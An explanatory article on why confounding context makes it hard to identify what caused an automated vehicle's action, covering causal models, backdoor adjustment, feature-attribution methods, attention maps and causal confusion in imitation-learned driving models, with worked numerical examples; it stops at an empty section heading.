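# Why confounding context makes it hard to isolate the main cause of an automated vehicle's behaviour

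## What does it mean to find the main cause of a vehicle's action, and how does context get in the way?

In many current automated vehicles, the core of the control software is a driving model, or planner, a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data into a planned path or a control command. The network learns to drive largely from recordings of human drivers, and nobody writes rules for when it should brake. A passenger, engineer or accident investigator who wants to know why the vehicle braked therefore needs an explanation model, which is any method for explaining why the vehicle acted. Explanation models may score the importance of the inputs, highlight regions of the camera image, draw a graph of causes or produce a sentence.

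Researchers call the vehicle under study the ego vehicle. Suppose an ego vehicle stops at a junction where the light has just turned red, the car ahead is braking, and a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. These things tend to occur together because the light also stops the car ahead, and the pedestrian may have pressed the button that turned it red. Over thousands of recorded stops, all three will be correlated with braking, so a method that looks for whatever accompanies braking will find all of them. Human drivers' actions often have several causes too, and Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *X-Blocks* that current models often struggle to isolate the dominant one from "confounding context".

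### Three questions behind one "why"

A person who asks why the vehicle braked may want to know any of the following:

1. What in the world warranted the braking?
2. What did the driving model rely on?
3. Which cause does the explanation name?

Traffic law and physics settle most questions about what warrants a response. A vehicle must stop for a red light and has little choice but to respond to a car braking a few metres ahead, whereas a pedestrian who stays on the kerb usually requires only attention. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning for driving models, turns this intuition into a definition. It classes a road user or signal as active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant one has no such influence now but could gain it through one realistic move within half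 a second, as when a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road and is moving forward. Anything else in view is a distractor. The definition depends on what the human driver in the recording would have done, which is a fair guide to what the scene warranted if that driver was competent. It is also hard to apply. A language model drafted the causal graphs for the scenes, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of 3,189 graphs. Most corrections changed an entity's status, usually from supposed cause to distractor.

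Reliance is how much a driving model's output changes when someone removes or alters a given input, so it is a property of the model alone. It can differ from warrant because a network trained to imitate drivers can do so better by using any cue that predicts their actions, even one they weren't responding to. *CADET* (2026), an audit of such planners, measured this difference in a planner named SparseDrive on nuScenes, a collection of street recordings from Boston and Singapore. On average, each causally relevant road user influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as each irrelevant one, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant road user displaced the plan as strongly as a genuine cause did.

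A faithful explanation identifies what the driving model actually relied on, whether or not that reliance was justified, so an explanation of one of those frames would be faithful if it identified the irrelevant road user. If a planner brakes for brake lights ahead but ignores traffic signals, "braking because the car ahead is braking" is a true explanation of its stop at the junction. That explanation should alarm an engineer, since the vehicle will drive through the next red light it meets on an empty road. "Braking because the light is red" gives a valid reason to stop and would satisfy most passengers, but it is false because the planner did not respond to the light.

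Explanations in words make this confusion easy, because the same network may produce both the explanation and the path. A vision-language-action driving model, for example, takes in images, writes out some reasoning and then plans a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model arrived at the action. Their example is a fallen tree that blocks the lane. If the tree is the model's stated reason for changing lanes, the model should drive straight on when the tree is removed. They also show that consistency between the image, the reasoning and the path is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could write a coherent account and still compute its path without using it.

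A driving model's stated reasoning sometimes doesn't even match its planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in scenes where the reasoning committed the model to moving left or right. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as chance would predict, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. Yet rewriting the driving content of AutoVLA's reasoning generally changed its path less than deleting the text or replacing it with filler. A model's reasoning can therefore match its path even when the meaning of the words has little effect on where the vehicle goes.

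### Observing and intervening

All three questions use the word "cause" or a similar word, and correlation alone cannot define it. The usual tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from the variables that directly determine it. A diagram of the model has an arrow for every such dependence. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) applies this framework to traffic safety and points out that the missing arrows are the informative ones, because omitting an arrow rules out a direct influence, while including one only allows for it.

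For the junction, let Z stand for a red light, S for braking by the car ahead (the lead car) and Y for braking by the ego vehicle. The equations are

Z = f_Z(U_Z)

S = f_S(Z, U_S)

Y = f_Y(Z, S, U_Y)

where the U terms collect everything that the model leaves out, such as how alert the other driver is. The light influences the lead car, and both influence the ego vehicle. Z is therefore a confounder of the relation between S and Y: it affects the supposed cause and the behaviour alike, and so makes them correlate beyond any effect of one on the other.

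One way to study what happens to Y when S takes the value 1 is to select the recorded approaches in which the lead car braked. The other is to make the lead car brake, whatever the light shows. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) distinguish conditioning on a variable, which narrows attention to certain cases and changes nothing, from intervening, which changes the system. They write the intervention as do(S = s). It replaces the equation for S with the fixed value s, which removes the arrow from the light to the lead car.

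The removal leaves two things as they were. The light is still red as often as before, and the ego vehicle still responds in the same way to any given combination of light and lead car. With the arrow gone, moreover, the lead car's braking carries no information about the light. It follows that the effect of the intervention can come from recorded data alone:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

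This is the backdoor formula. Ordinary conditioning gives nearly the same expression:

P(Y | S = s) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z | S = s)

Only the last factor differs, and that difference accounts for all of the confounding. Conditioning weights each state of the light by how common it is among approaches in which the lead car did s, while intervening weights it by how common it is overall.

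The backdoor criterion states which choices of Z make the formula work. The variables in Z must block every path between S and Y that has an arrow pointing into S (here, only S ← Z → Y), and none of them may be an effect of S. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) proposes that a confounder is a variable, fixed before the supposed cause acts, that belongs to some minimal set sufficient for adjustment. It rejects the looser practice of treating any variable as a confounder if controlling for it changes the estimate. A variable that can reduce the bias but never helps to eliminate it is a "surrogate confounder". For example, if a data set records whether cross traffic was moving but not the state of the light, the cross traffic is a surrogate confounder.

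### The red light in numbers

Suppose the light is red on 40% of approaches to the junction. The lead car brakes with probability 0.8 if the light is red and 0.1 if it is not. The table shows 1,000 approaches, with assumed probabilities that the ego vehicle brakes in each situation.

| Situation | Approaches | Probability that the ego vehicle brakes | Approaches in which it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
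| Red light, lead car brakes | 320 | 0.9 | 288 |
| Red light, lead car does not brake | 80 | 0.7 | 56 |
| No red light, lead car brakes | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| No red light, lead car does not brake | 540 | 0.1 | 54 |

The lead car brakes in 380 approaches, and the ego vehicle brakes in 318 of those, or 84%. In the other 620, the ego vehicle brakes 110 times, or 18%. The difference is large (0.84 − 0.18 = 0.66), but it may partly reflect the traffic light, which is red in 84% of the approaches where the lead car brakes and in 13% of the rest.

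By the backdoor formula, if something made the lead car brake on every approach, the ego vehicle would brake with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. (This equals the observed difference only by coincidence.) If something kept the lead car from ever braking, the probability would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. The causal effect is therefore 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, which is a little under half of the observed difference, and the light accounts for the rest.

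The correction matters most when the aim is to rank causes. The ego vehicle brakes on 86% of approaches with a red light and 14% of those without, a difference of 0.72. Nothing in this model confounds the relationship between the light and braking, so 0.72 is also the light's causal effect. The observed differences for the light and the lead car are similar, at 0.72 and 0.66, but the light's causal effect is more than twice the lead car's.

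The comparison is even more misleading for the pedestrian. Suppose that someone is waiting at the kerb on half of the approaches with a red light and a tenth of the others, and that their presence has no effect on the ego vehicle's braking. The vehicle will still brake on 69% of the approaches with a pedestrian and 33% of those without. This difference of 0.36 comes entirely from the light, and it is larger than the real effect of the lead car.

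These are averages over many approaches, but a passenger usually asks about a single stop. That is a counterfactual question about what would have happened on that occasion if one thing had been different. The ego vehicle stopped on 288 of the 320 approaches with both a red light and a braking lead car. If the lead car had not braked on those approaches, the ego vehicle would have braked on about 224 of them. So, assuming that a braking lead car never keeps the ego vehicle from braking, 64 of the 288 stops depended on the lead car. By the same reasoning, 128 depended on the light, with the lead car's behaviour unchanged. At least 96 stops would therefore still have happened if either one alone had been absent, which philosophers call overdetermination. The data do not show which group a particular stop belongs to.

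### What "context" can be

Engineers and researchers use "context" broadly to mean the surroundings of an action, such as road layout, signals, traffic density and weather. These factors can relate to the cause in question in quite different ways, and the right way to treat each factor depends on how it relates to that cause.

If a contextual factor is a confounder, the analyst should adjust for it. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of traffic density, which affects both the time to collision with the vehicle in front and the decision to change lanes. To isolate the effect of time to collision, the analyst should compare situations of equal density.

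A mediator lies between the cause and the action and passes the effect along. In another of Manzour and colleagues' examples, a vehicle's high speed relative to the one in front shortens the time to collision, which prompts a lane change. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. At the junction, the lead car is a mediator because the light affects the ego vehicle partly by stopping the lead car. An analyst who controls for the lead car, by averaging over how often it brakes, will estimate the light's effect as 0.52 instead of 0.72. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the data alone, because the table of frequencies would look the same if the arrow between Z and S ran the other way. Only knowledge of how traffic lights work rules that out.

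Context may also change the size of another factor's effect. Braking by the lead car raises the probability that the ego vehicle brakes by 0.2 when the light is red and by 0.4 when it is not. The figure of 0.32 is a weighted average of the two and describes neither situation, so it is more useful to give a separate effect for each state of the context. Koopmann and colleagues take this approach further and define context as a set of statements about a scene that the analyst holds true throughout. A model that covers only dry urban junctions by day needs fewer variables than one for all roads, but its conclusions apply only to those conditions.

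Finally, what looks like background may be a second real cause. A braking lead car is a reason to brake whether or not the light is red, so an analysis that treated it only as something that tends to accompany a red light would be as wrong as one that gave it the full 0.66.

One object can fill several of these roles at once. The light is a cause of the braking, a confounder when the question is about the lead car, and a factor that changes the size of the lead car's effect. The pedestrian, who seems to be only a bystander, is an upstream cause if they pressed the button, and the light is then the mediator. Whether an object counts as a cause or as context therefore depends on the question being asked.

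Keeping only some records can distort the analysis further. Many driving logs save only notable events, such as hard braking. Over all 1,000 approaches, the lead car brakes 70 percentage points more often when the light is red than when it isn't, but among the 428 approaches in which the ego vehicle braked, the gap is 48 points. Selecting on a common effect, here the ego vehicle's braking, changes the relation between its causes, because when one cause is absent, the other is more likely to be the reason. An analyst who has only the saved events will misjudge how closely the red light and the lead car's braking are related.

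### Why recorded driving and driving models pose different problems

Records of real traffic show what drivers did, but not what the same drivers would have done if, for example, the car ahead had not braked. Experiments in real traffic could help answer that question, but they are rarely an option. Koopmann and colleagues note that researchers can justify trials in public traffic only if they expect them not to increase the danger, that informed consent from everyone on the road is almost impossible to obtain, and that no one may ice a road to study skidding. Proving grounds and simulators avoid these difficulties, but their results apply to real traffic only if causes work the same way in both settings.

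That leaves adjustment, which depends on an argument that the diagram is right. The argument can fail because something is missing from the records. Chembu and colleagues describe two vehicles that brake at the same moment for a hazard outside the camera's view. In the recording, one vehicle appears to cause the other's braking, and there is no recorded variable with which to correct the mistake. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show that with an unmeasured common cause, and no further structure to exploit, the data are not enough to determine how much of a correlation is causal. Adjustment can also fail when causes occur together too often. The formula needs cases of every combination, and only 80 of the 1,000 approaches had a red light without a braking lead car. If the lead car had braked at every red light, there would be no such cases to reweight. Manzour and colleagues put their estimates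 through several robustness checks, one of which replaces the supposed cause with a random one to see whether the effect disappears, but they say that passing does not prove the causal graph correct.

A driving model is easier to study because it can be rerun on any input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of a situation from the values fed into the algorithm. The true features may influence one another, but the input values are the causes of the output, and setting one by hand breaks its link with the others. In their simplest example, a function has two inputs that always agree in the data, but it uses only the first. A score based on observed correlations gives the unused input half of the credit, while a score based on interventions gives it none. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020)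 similarly argues that an explanation of a bank's lending model should credit only the features the model uses.

In driving, researchers can intervene directly on what the vehicle sees. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes using image-editing software to turn a green light red in the front camera picture, or to add or remove a pedestrian or a stop sign. The researchers then run the planner again with the same past motion and intended route. Any change in the plan comes from the edit rather than a hidden common cause, because the edit alone determined which picture the planner received.

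Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's reasoning assumes that an intervention has no side effects, but edits to images often do. Manalu and colleagues, who erased objects from camera frames, discarded cases in which a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained, since a planner could respond to the glare. Simulators raise the same concern on a larger scale. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compared 288 simulated scenarios with and without working lights on the other vehicles, and concluded that a simulator with static lights changes the behaviour of the planner under test in about a quarter of rare and difficult scenarios. Even a clean edit can produce a scene that never occurs, such as a red light with traffic streaming through it, and the planner's response to that scene may not bear on ordinary driving. An edit also differs from the corresponding real event. When a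 real lead car brakes, its lights come on, the gap shrinks and the ego vehicle's own recent motion begins to change, whereas an edit to the brake lights changes only the lights.

Interacting causes are the other obstacle, and they would remain even if scenes could be edited perfectly. If a planner would brake for either the light or the lead car alone, erasing just one of them changes nothing, and a tester who erases them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Testing combinations helps, but it may not yield a single answer. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of obstacles that still make a system crash when everything else is removed from the scene, and a scene can contain more than one such set.

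## Why do importance scores and attention maps mistake background for cause?

Engineers who want to know what a driving model relied on often start with an attribution method, which is quicker than editing scenes. The method takes one input and the model's output, and gives each part of the input a number for its share in that output. The parts may be pixels, or objects with properties such as distance and speed. A share only makes sense relative to what the output would have been otherwise, so every method has to assume some alternative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that none is free of such assumptions. The assumptions matter most when parts of the input are correlated, because the data then contain few cases of one part without the other.

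### How the common methods work

The simplest importance score is the gradient. If f(x) is the model's output for inputs x₁ to x_d, the gradient score of input i is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes slightly. For a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores are the weights w₁ and w₂. Each score is calculated with the other inputs held fixed, even if the inputs always change together on the road. The gradient can also miss an obvious cause. A planner that is already braking as hard as it can will not brake harder for a slightly brighter red light, so the light's gradient is close to zero.

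Integrated gradients avoid this second problem. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs.

Occlusion is a more direct method, in which the analyst covers part of the input with a filler, such as a grey patch, and records how much the output changes. Permutation importance works similarly over a whole data set. It shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. When inputs are correlated, both methods produce combinations that were rare or absent in the model's training data.

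Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂ to show how much the baseline matters. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the car ahead is close, x₂ is 1 if its brake lights are on, and a planner brakes only when both are true. If neither is true in the baseline scene, integrated gradients give each input half of the credit. If the car is already close in the baseline scene but its brake lights are off, the brake lights get all of the credit. Occluding the inputs one at a time gives each a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. None of these results is wrong, because each compares the scene with a different alternative.

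Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time. Each input's contribution is the change in the expected output when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Given v, this is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that the scores add up to the total and that an input which never changes v scores zero. But a neural network can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide what to put in their place, which the formula doesn't specify.

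Attention weights are numbers that the network computes as part of producing its output. A typical design divides the camera image into a grid, gives each cell a weight so that the weights add up to one, and multiplies each cell's features by its weight before passing them to later layers. A high weight means that the cell's features were passed on strongly, but later layers may still not use them. If two regions carry the same information, the network can perform equally well by attending to either.

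### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose that in every recorded approach to a junction, the light was red (x₁ = 1) exactly when the lead car braked (x₂ = 1). A linear planner has to output 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is. Any weights that add up to 1 will do:

- w = (1, 0) responds only to the light.
- w = (0, 1) responds only to the lead car.
- w = (½, ½) responds equally to both.
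- w = (3, −2) treats the lead car's braking as a reason not to brake.

Infinitely many other sets of weights fit the records perfectly. Training settles on one set for reasons unrelated to traffic, such as the random values the weights started from. A gradient score accurately reflects the weights the planner uses, but it doesn't show which of the two events warranted the braking.

This can happen even when the inputs do not agree perfectly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose retraining can produce one model that relies more on input A and another that relies more on input B. A complete ranking must put one input first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the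 ranking will be wrong for one of the models.

Caraker and colleagues found that importance rankings were unstable across retrained models in 68% of 77 public data sets. In a set of tumour measurements, two inputs with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, so their order was almost random. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one of the two was clearly more important. Correlation makes rankings unstable when the inputs are also about equally useful, as a red light and a braking lead car may well be. Neural networks were less stable than the boosted decision trees used in most of the tests, with 87% of input pairs unstable compared with 37%. None of this was driving data, and the inputs were columns in a table rather than objects in a scene.

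Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging their scores and reporting a tie where the average shows no clear difference. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models brought the rate of swaps below 1%, although the two tumour measurements still swapped 30% of the time. The average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, but a passenger's vehicle runs only one of them, and that one may depend entirely on the lead car.

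### A useful input that has nothing to do with the outcome

An input can also earn a high score without being related to the outcome at all. Suppose a camera measures how red the signal looks, but low sun adds glare to the reading. Let z be 1 if the light is red and −1 if it isn't, and let η be the glare. The planner receives two inputs:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The second input, x₂, measures only the glare, which is equally common at red and green lights, so x₂ alone can't predict the signal, but it is needed to interpret the first input, x₁. A reading of x₁ = 2 could mean a red light with a glare of 1 or a green light with a glare of 3, and x₂ shows which. The best weights are +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, since x₁ − x₂ equals the signal z exactly. The glare therefore gets a gradient score as large as the signal's.

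Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it helps by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues used this example in 2014 to warn against reading a linear model's weights as a list of what matters. In the causal diagram, the light and the glare both influence x₁, so among cases with the same x₁, more glare makes a red light less likely. Holding a common effect fixed changes how its causes are related, which also happens in the driving logs that save only braking events.

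*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a range of methods in a more general case, where the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. In one illustrated setting, with c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's. In other cases the paper describes, it is more than twice as large, so keeping only the top-ranked inputs does not reliably exclude the suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, permutation importance, the usual Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case being explained, all give the suppressor a nonzero score. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor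 variables* (2021), found the same weakness experimentally in many popular methods.

A few methods did give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, so it uses the statistics of the data as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues favour such methods because they think an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

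That requirement is reasonable for someone studying traffic signals, but an engineer has grounds to reject it. The planner does use the glare reading, and it will start to misjudge lights if that sensor fails. A high score correctly shows this reliance, and it misleads only a reader who takes it as a claim about why vehicles should stop. Association is also a poor way to filter out background, because a score based on covariance will be positive for the pedestrian at the kerb even if the planner ignores pedestrians completely.

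### The dispute over Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP software in 2017, proposed conditional filling, which replaces missing inputs with the values they tend to take given the known ones. Because these conditional distributions are hard to estimate, the software instead drew the missing values from their overall distribution, as if the inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues argued that this shortcut was the correct method and that the official definition was mistaken. Drawing the missing inputs without regard to the known ones amounts to intervening on the model's inputs, so it is called interventional filling.

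Suppose a planner at the junction brakes whenever the light is red and ignores pedestrians. With the same traffic as before, the light is red on 40% of all approaches and on 77% of those with a pedestrian. In the scene to be explained, the light is red and a pedestrian is waiting.

| Known inputs | Expected braking, conditional filling | Expected braking, interventional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
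| Red light | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With conditional filling, revealing the pedestrian first raises expected braking by 0.37, and revealing the pedestrian second adds nothing. The average is 0.18, so the pedestrian is credited with 31% of the 0.60 to be explained, even though the planner doesn't respond to pedestrians. With interventional filling, the pedestrian gets zero and the light gets the full 0.60.

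Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of value numerically, using linear models. They defined an input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. On simulated data and smartphone motion recordings, interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional values did. But for a linear model, this standard is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiment measures only how far conditional values depart from that definition. The choice between definitions still rests on the argument about what the scores are for.

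The argument for conditional filling is that interventional filling feeds the model inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey point out that if two inputs always agree in the data, interventional filling has to evaluate the model where they disagree. Training did not determine the model's output there, so two planners could behave identically in every real scene and still receive different scores because their outputs differ on impossible ones.

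Defenders of interventional filling can answer that this difference is what an engineer needs to find. A planner that responds to lights and one that responds to lead cars may behave the same way on all recorded traffic, but only the first will stop at a red light on an empty road. This reply is strong when the unusual combination of inputs could happen. It is much weaker for raw pixels, because replacing some of them with pixels from other images produces a patchwork that no camera would record.

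Conditional filling is also reasonable when the goal is to predict what the vehicle will do from partial knowledge of the scene. A waiting pedestrian is then informative, and a score should show it. But such a score measures what an observer can infer, and it changes with the traffic. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that when inputs are independent and normally distributed, each one's SHAP value depends on that input alone, while correlation spreads credit across the others. A conditional score could therefore change because a city retimed its lights, even if the planner stayed the same. By contrast, in a linear example in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), the interventional value of an input is its coefficient times its value, whatever the correlation.

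A third position uses causal knowledge about the inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) treats interventional values as explaining the algorithm, but also counts how each feature affects the prediction through its real-world effects on other features. It then splits the total into direct and indirect parts. If a planner responds only to the lead car, the light has only an indirect effect, by making the lead car stop. The pedestrian gets no credit unless they pressed the button. This is closer to what people mean by a cause, but it requires a correct causal diagram, and the correct diagram is often uncertain.

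The methods make opposite mistakes on the two kinds of background input:

| Method | Credits a correlated input that the model ignores? | Credits a suppressor that the model uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or occlusion | No | Yes |
| Interventional Shapley values | No | Yes |
| Conditional Shapley values | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance with the model's output | Yes | No |

The first two rows, where both answers are correct, are the better choice for an engineer who wants to know about reliance. But the choice of filling does not remove the instability under retraining. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, two equally influential and highly correlated inputs kept swapping places under both the ordinary and the interventional settings of the SHAP software, though SHAP only approximates the theoretical definitions.

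### Filtering an attention map

Attention maps looked promising for driving because they come with the network's output and are easy to display. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, were early to test whether the regions a network highlighted affected its output. They trained a network to predict steering from front-camera video, using about 16 hours of footage from three collections. The network divided each image into 200 cells and gave each cell an attention weight. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On one collection, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on the settings, and 2.54 degrees without it.

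The attention maps covered more of the image than the network needed. Kim and Canny explain that an attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, so it will highlight trees and bushes where road signs usually stand. The layer has learned a correlation between position and content, and later layers identify what is there.

Kim and Canny therefore added a filter. They scattered 500 random points over the attention map, with more where attention was high, and grouped them into clusters. They blacked out each cluster in the camera image, ran the network again and measured how much its steering prediction worsened. The map shown to the user kept only the clusters that made a difference. The filter removed 62% of the clusters on one dataset and 58% on another, so more than half of the highlighted clusters had no appreciable effect on the steering.

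The result is good evidence against taking attention at face value, but the filter has the usual weaknesses of occlusion. It removes one blob at a time, so it could discard both lane markings if either was enough to steer by. Black patches are also unnatural on a road, and the network may react to the patch itself. Most of the driving was on motorways in clear daylight, and Kim and Canny excluded frames in which the vehicle had stopped, so the figures cover steering but not braking at junctions. Finally, the network used any blob that survives the filter, but that blob could still be a shadow or a roadside hedge that merely tends to accompany a bend.

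### Can a heat map reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

One of the main reasons to draw heat maps is to find this kind of misplaced reliance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps can reveal it, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a false cue (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They then confirmed that the trained models relied on the cue by adding it to other images and checking that the prediction switched to that class. They also trained models that ignored the cue, for comparison.

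Four gradient-based methods could find the tag when the testers knew to look for it. On the hand X-rays, the heat maps for models that used the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps for models that did not use the tag also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the similarities were 0.71 to 0.88 for models that used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not, so a bright patch over the tag was almost no evidence that a model used it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the testers knew about it. Many driving conditions, such as haze or low sun, also affect the whole picture and leave no single object to highlight.

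Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The median rating for models that relied on a false cue was 4 without any explanation and 3 with a heat map, so the maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the model. The heat-map rating was still 3 when people were warned about possible false cues. The only group to reject the faulty models, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests the influence of concepts named in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Even so, the experiment with users gives strong reason not to rely on noticing something odd in a heat map.

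### Equally good models with different explanations

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of retraining in driving scenes. The title refers to the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well but work differently. The researchers used 2,131 scenes from the nuScenes street recordings, with human labels for the objects relevant to the driver's decision. They represented each scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and links describing their relative positions and movement in terms such as "close" or "far". The models predicted the ego vehicle's action, and the researchers used them to identify the object that best explained it.

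One group was 100 boosted-tree models, which processed the ego vehicle and one other object at a time and all performed within 2% of one another. The other group began as 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene at once, and the researchers kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. They used SHAP to rank about 40 features of the relevant object by importance. They then used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

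| Models | Agreement, all predictions | Agreement, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The neural networks' agreement is barely above chance, since 32 random rankings would give an average W of about 0.03. Some of the rise in W for correct predictions may occur only because the models that predicted wrongly are excluded. This leaves fewer rankings to compare, and W tends to be higher with fewer rankings (two random ones average 0.5).

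Low agreement over 40 features might not matter if the models agreed on the top few. Spieker and colleagues report that they did, with scores of 0.6 to 0.9 on another measure, Fleiss' kappa. These scores are weak evidence of agreement because the measure, as they describe it, treats "important" and "not important" as equally likely by chance. If each model picked a single top feature at random, the models would still agree that nearly all the others were unimportant, and kappa would be about 0.9.

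Spieker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Several features may predict the same action equally well, like the two inputs that always agree, or the networks may have enough spare capacity to compute the same answer in many ways. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether two models that disagree both rely on legitimate reasons or one of them relies on background. The task assumes that each action has a single cause, and Spieker and colleagues know of no large data set that labels several causes per action. They propose removing the supposedly relevant objects from the scenes to see how the models respond.

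## How does a driving model learn the wrong cue, and can training remove it?

A driving model usually learns to rely on background during training. The simplest way to train a planner by imitation is behavioural cloning, in which the network receives the camera images and other readings from one moment of a recorded drive and outputs an action. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring that action closer to the human driver's. Any input that predicts the driver's action helps with this, so the network may come to rely on one that accompanies the action without causing it. Researchers call this fault causal confusion.

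### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem using a driving model whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the indicator is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

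The indicator is an effect of braking, but it can still predict braking because each stop lasts for many frames. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and contains one ten-second stop per minute. A model that brakes whenever the indicator is already on will be wrong in only two of every 600 frames, when the driver starts braking and when the driver releases the pedal. The model is 99.7% accurate on the recording, but it will never start braking when it drives a vehicle itself, because the light stays off until the model brakes. Testing it on other recordings won't reveal the fault, because a human driver controls the light in those too.

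De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games rather than on a car. They gave the network the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. Networks without this input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the number made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in unseen recordings but worse at playing.

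Their evidence from driving comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the networks drove, the one given past positions covered about half the distance and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although collision counts varied widely.

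As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed finding the causes by experiment. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained one network to work with any of them. For each training example, they chose a random set, erased the other inputs and indicated which ones remained. They then let the network act with different sets and used the scores to learn which inputs to keep. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, the resulting network did as well as one that had never been given the extra number.

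The method needs inputs that each describe a separate factor. Pixels don't do this, so for the games another network first had to compress the pictures into 30 or 50 numbers. De Haan and colleagues did not test the method on driving. That would mean letting many wrong candidate models drive, which is practical only in a simulator.

### Hidden cause or feedback loop?

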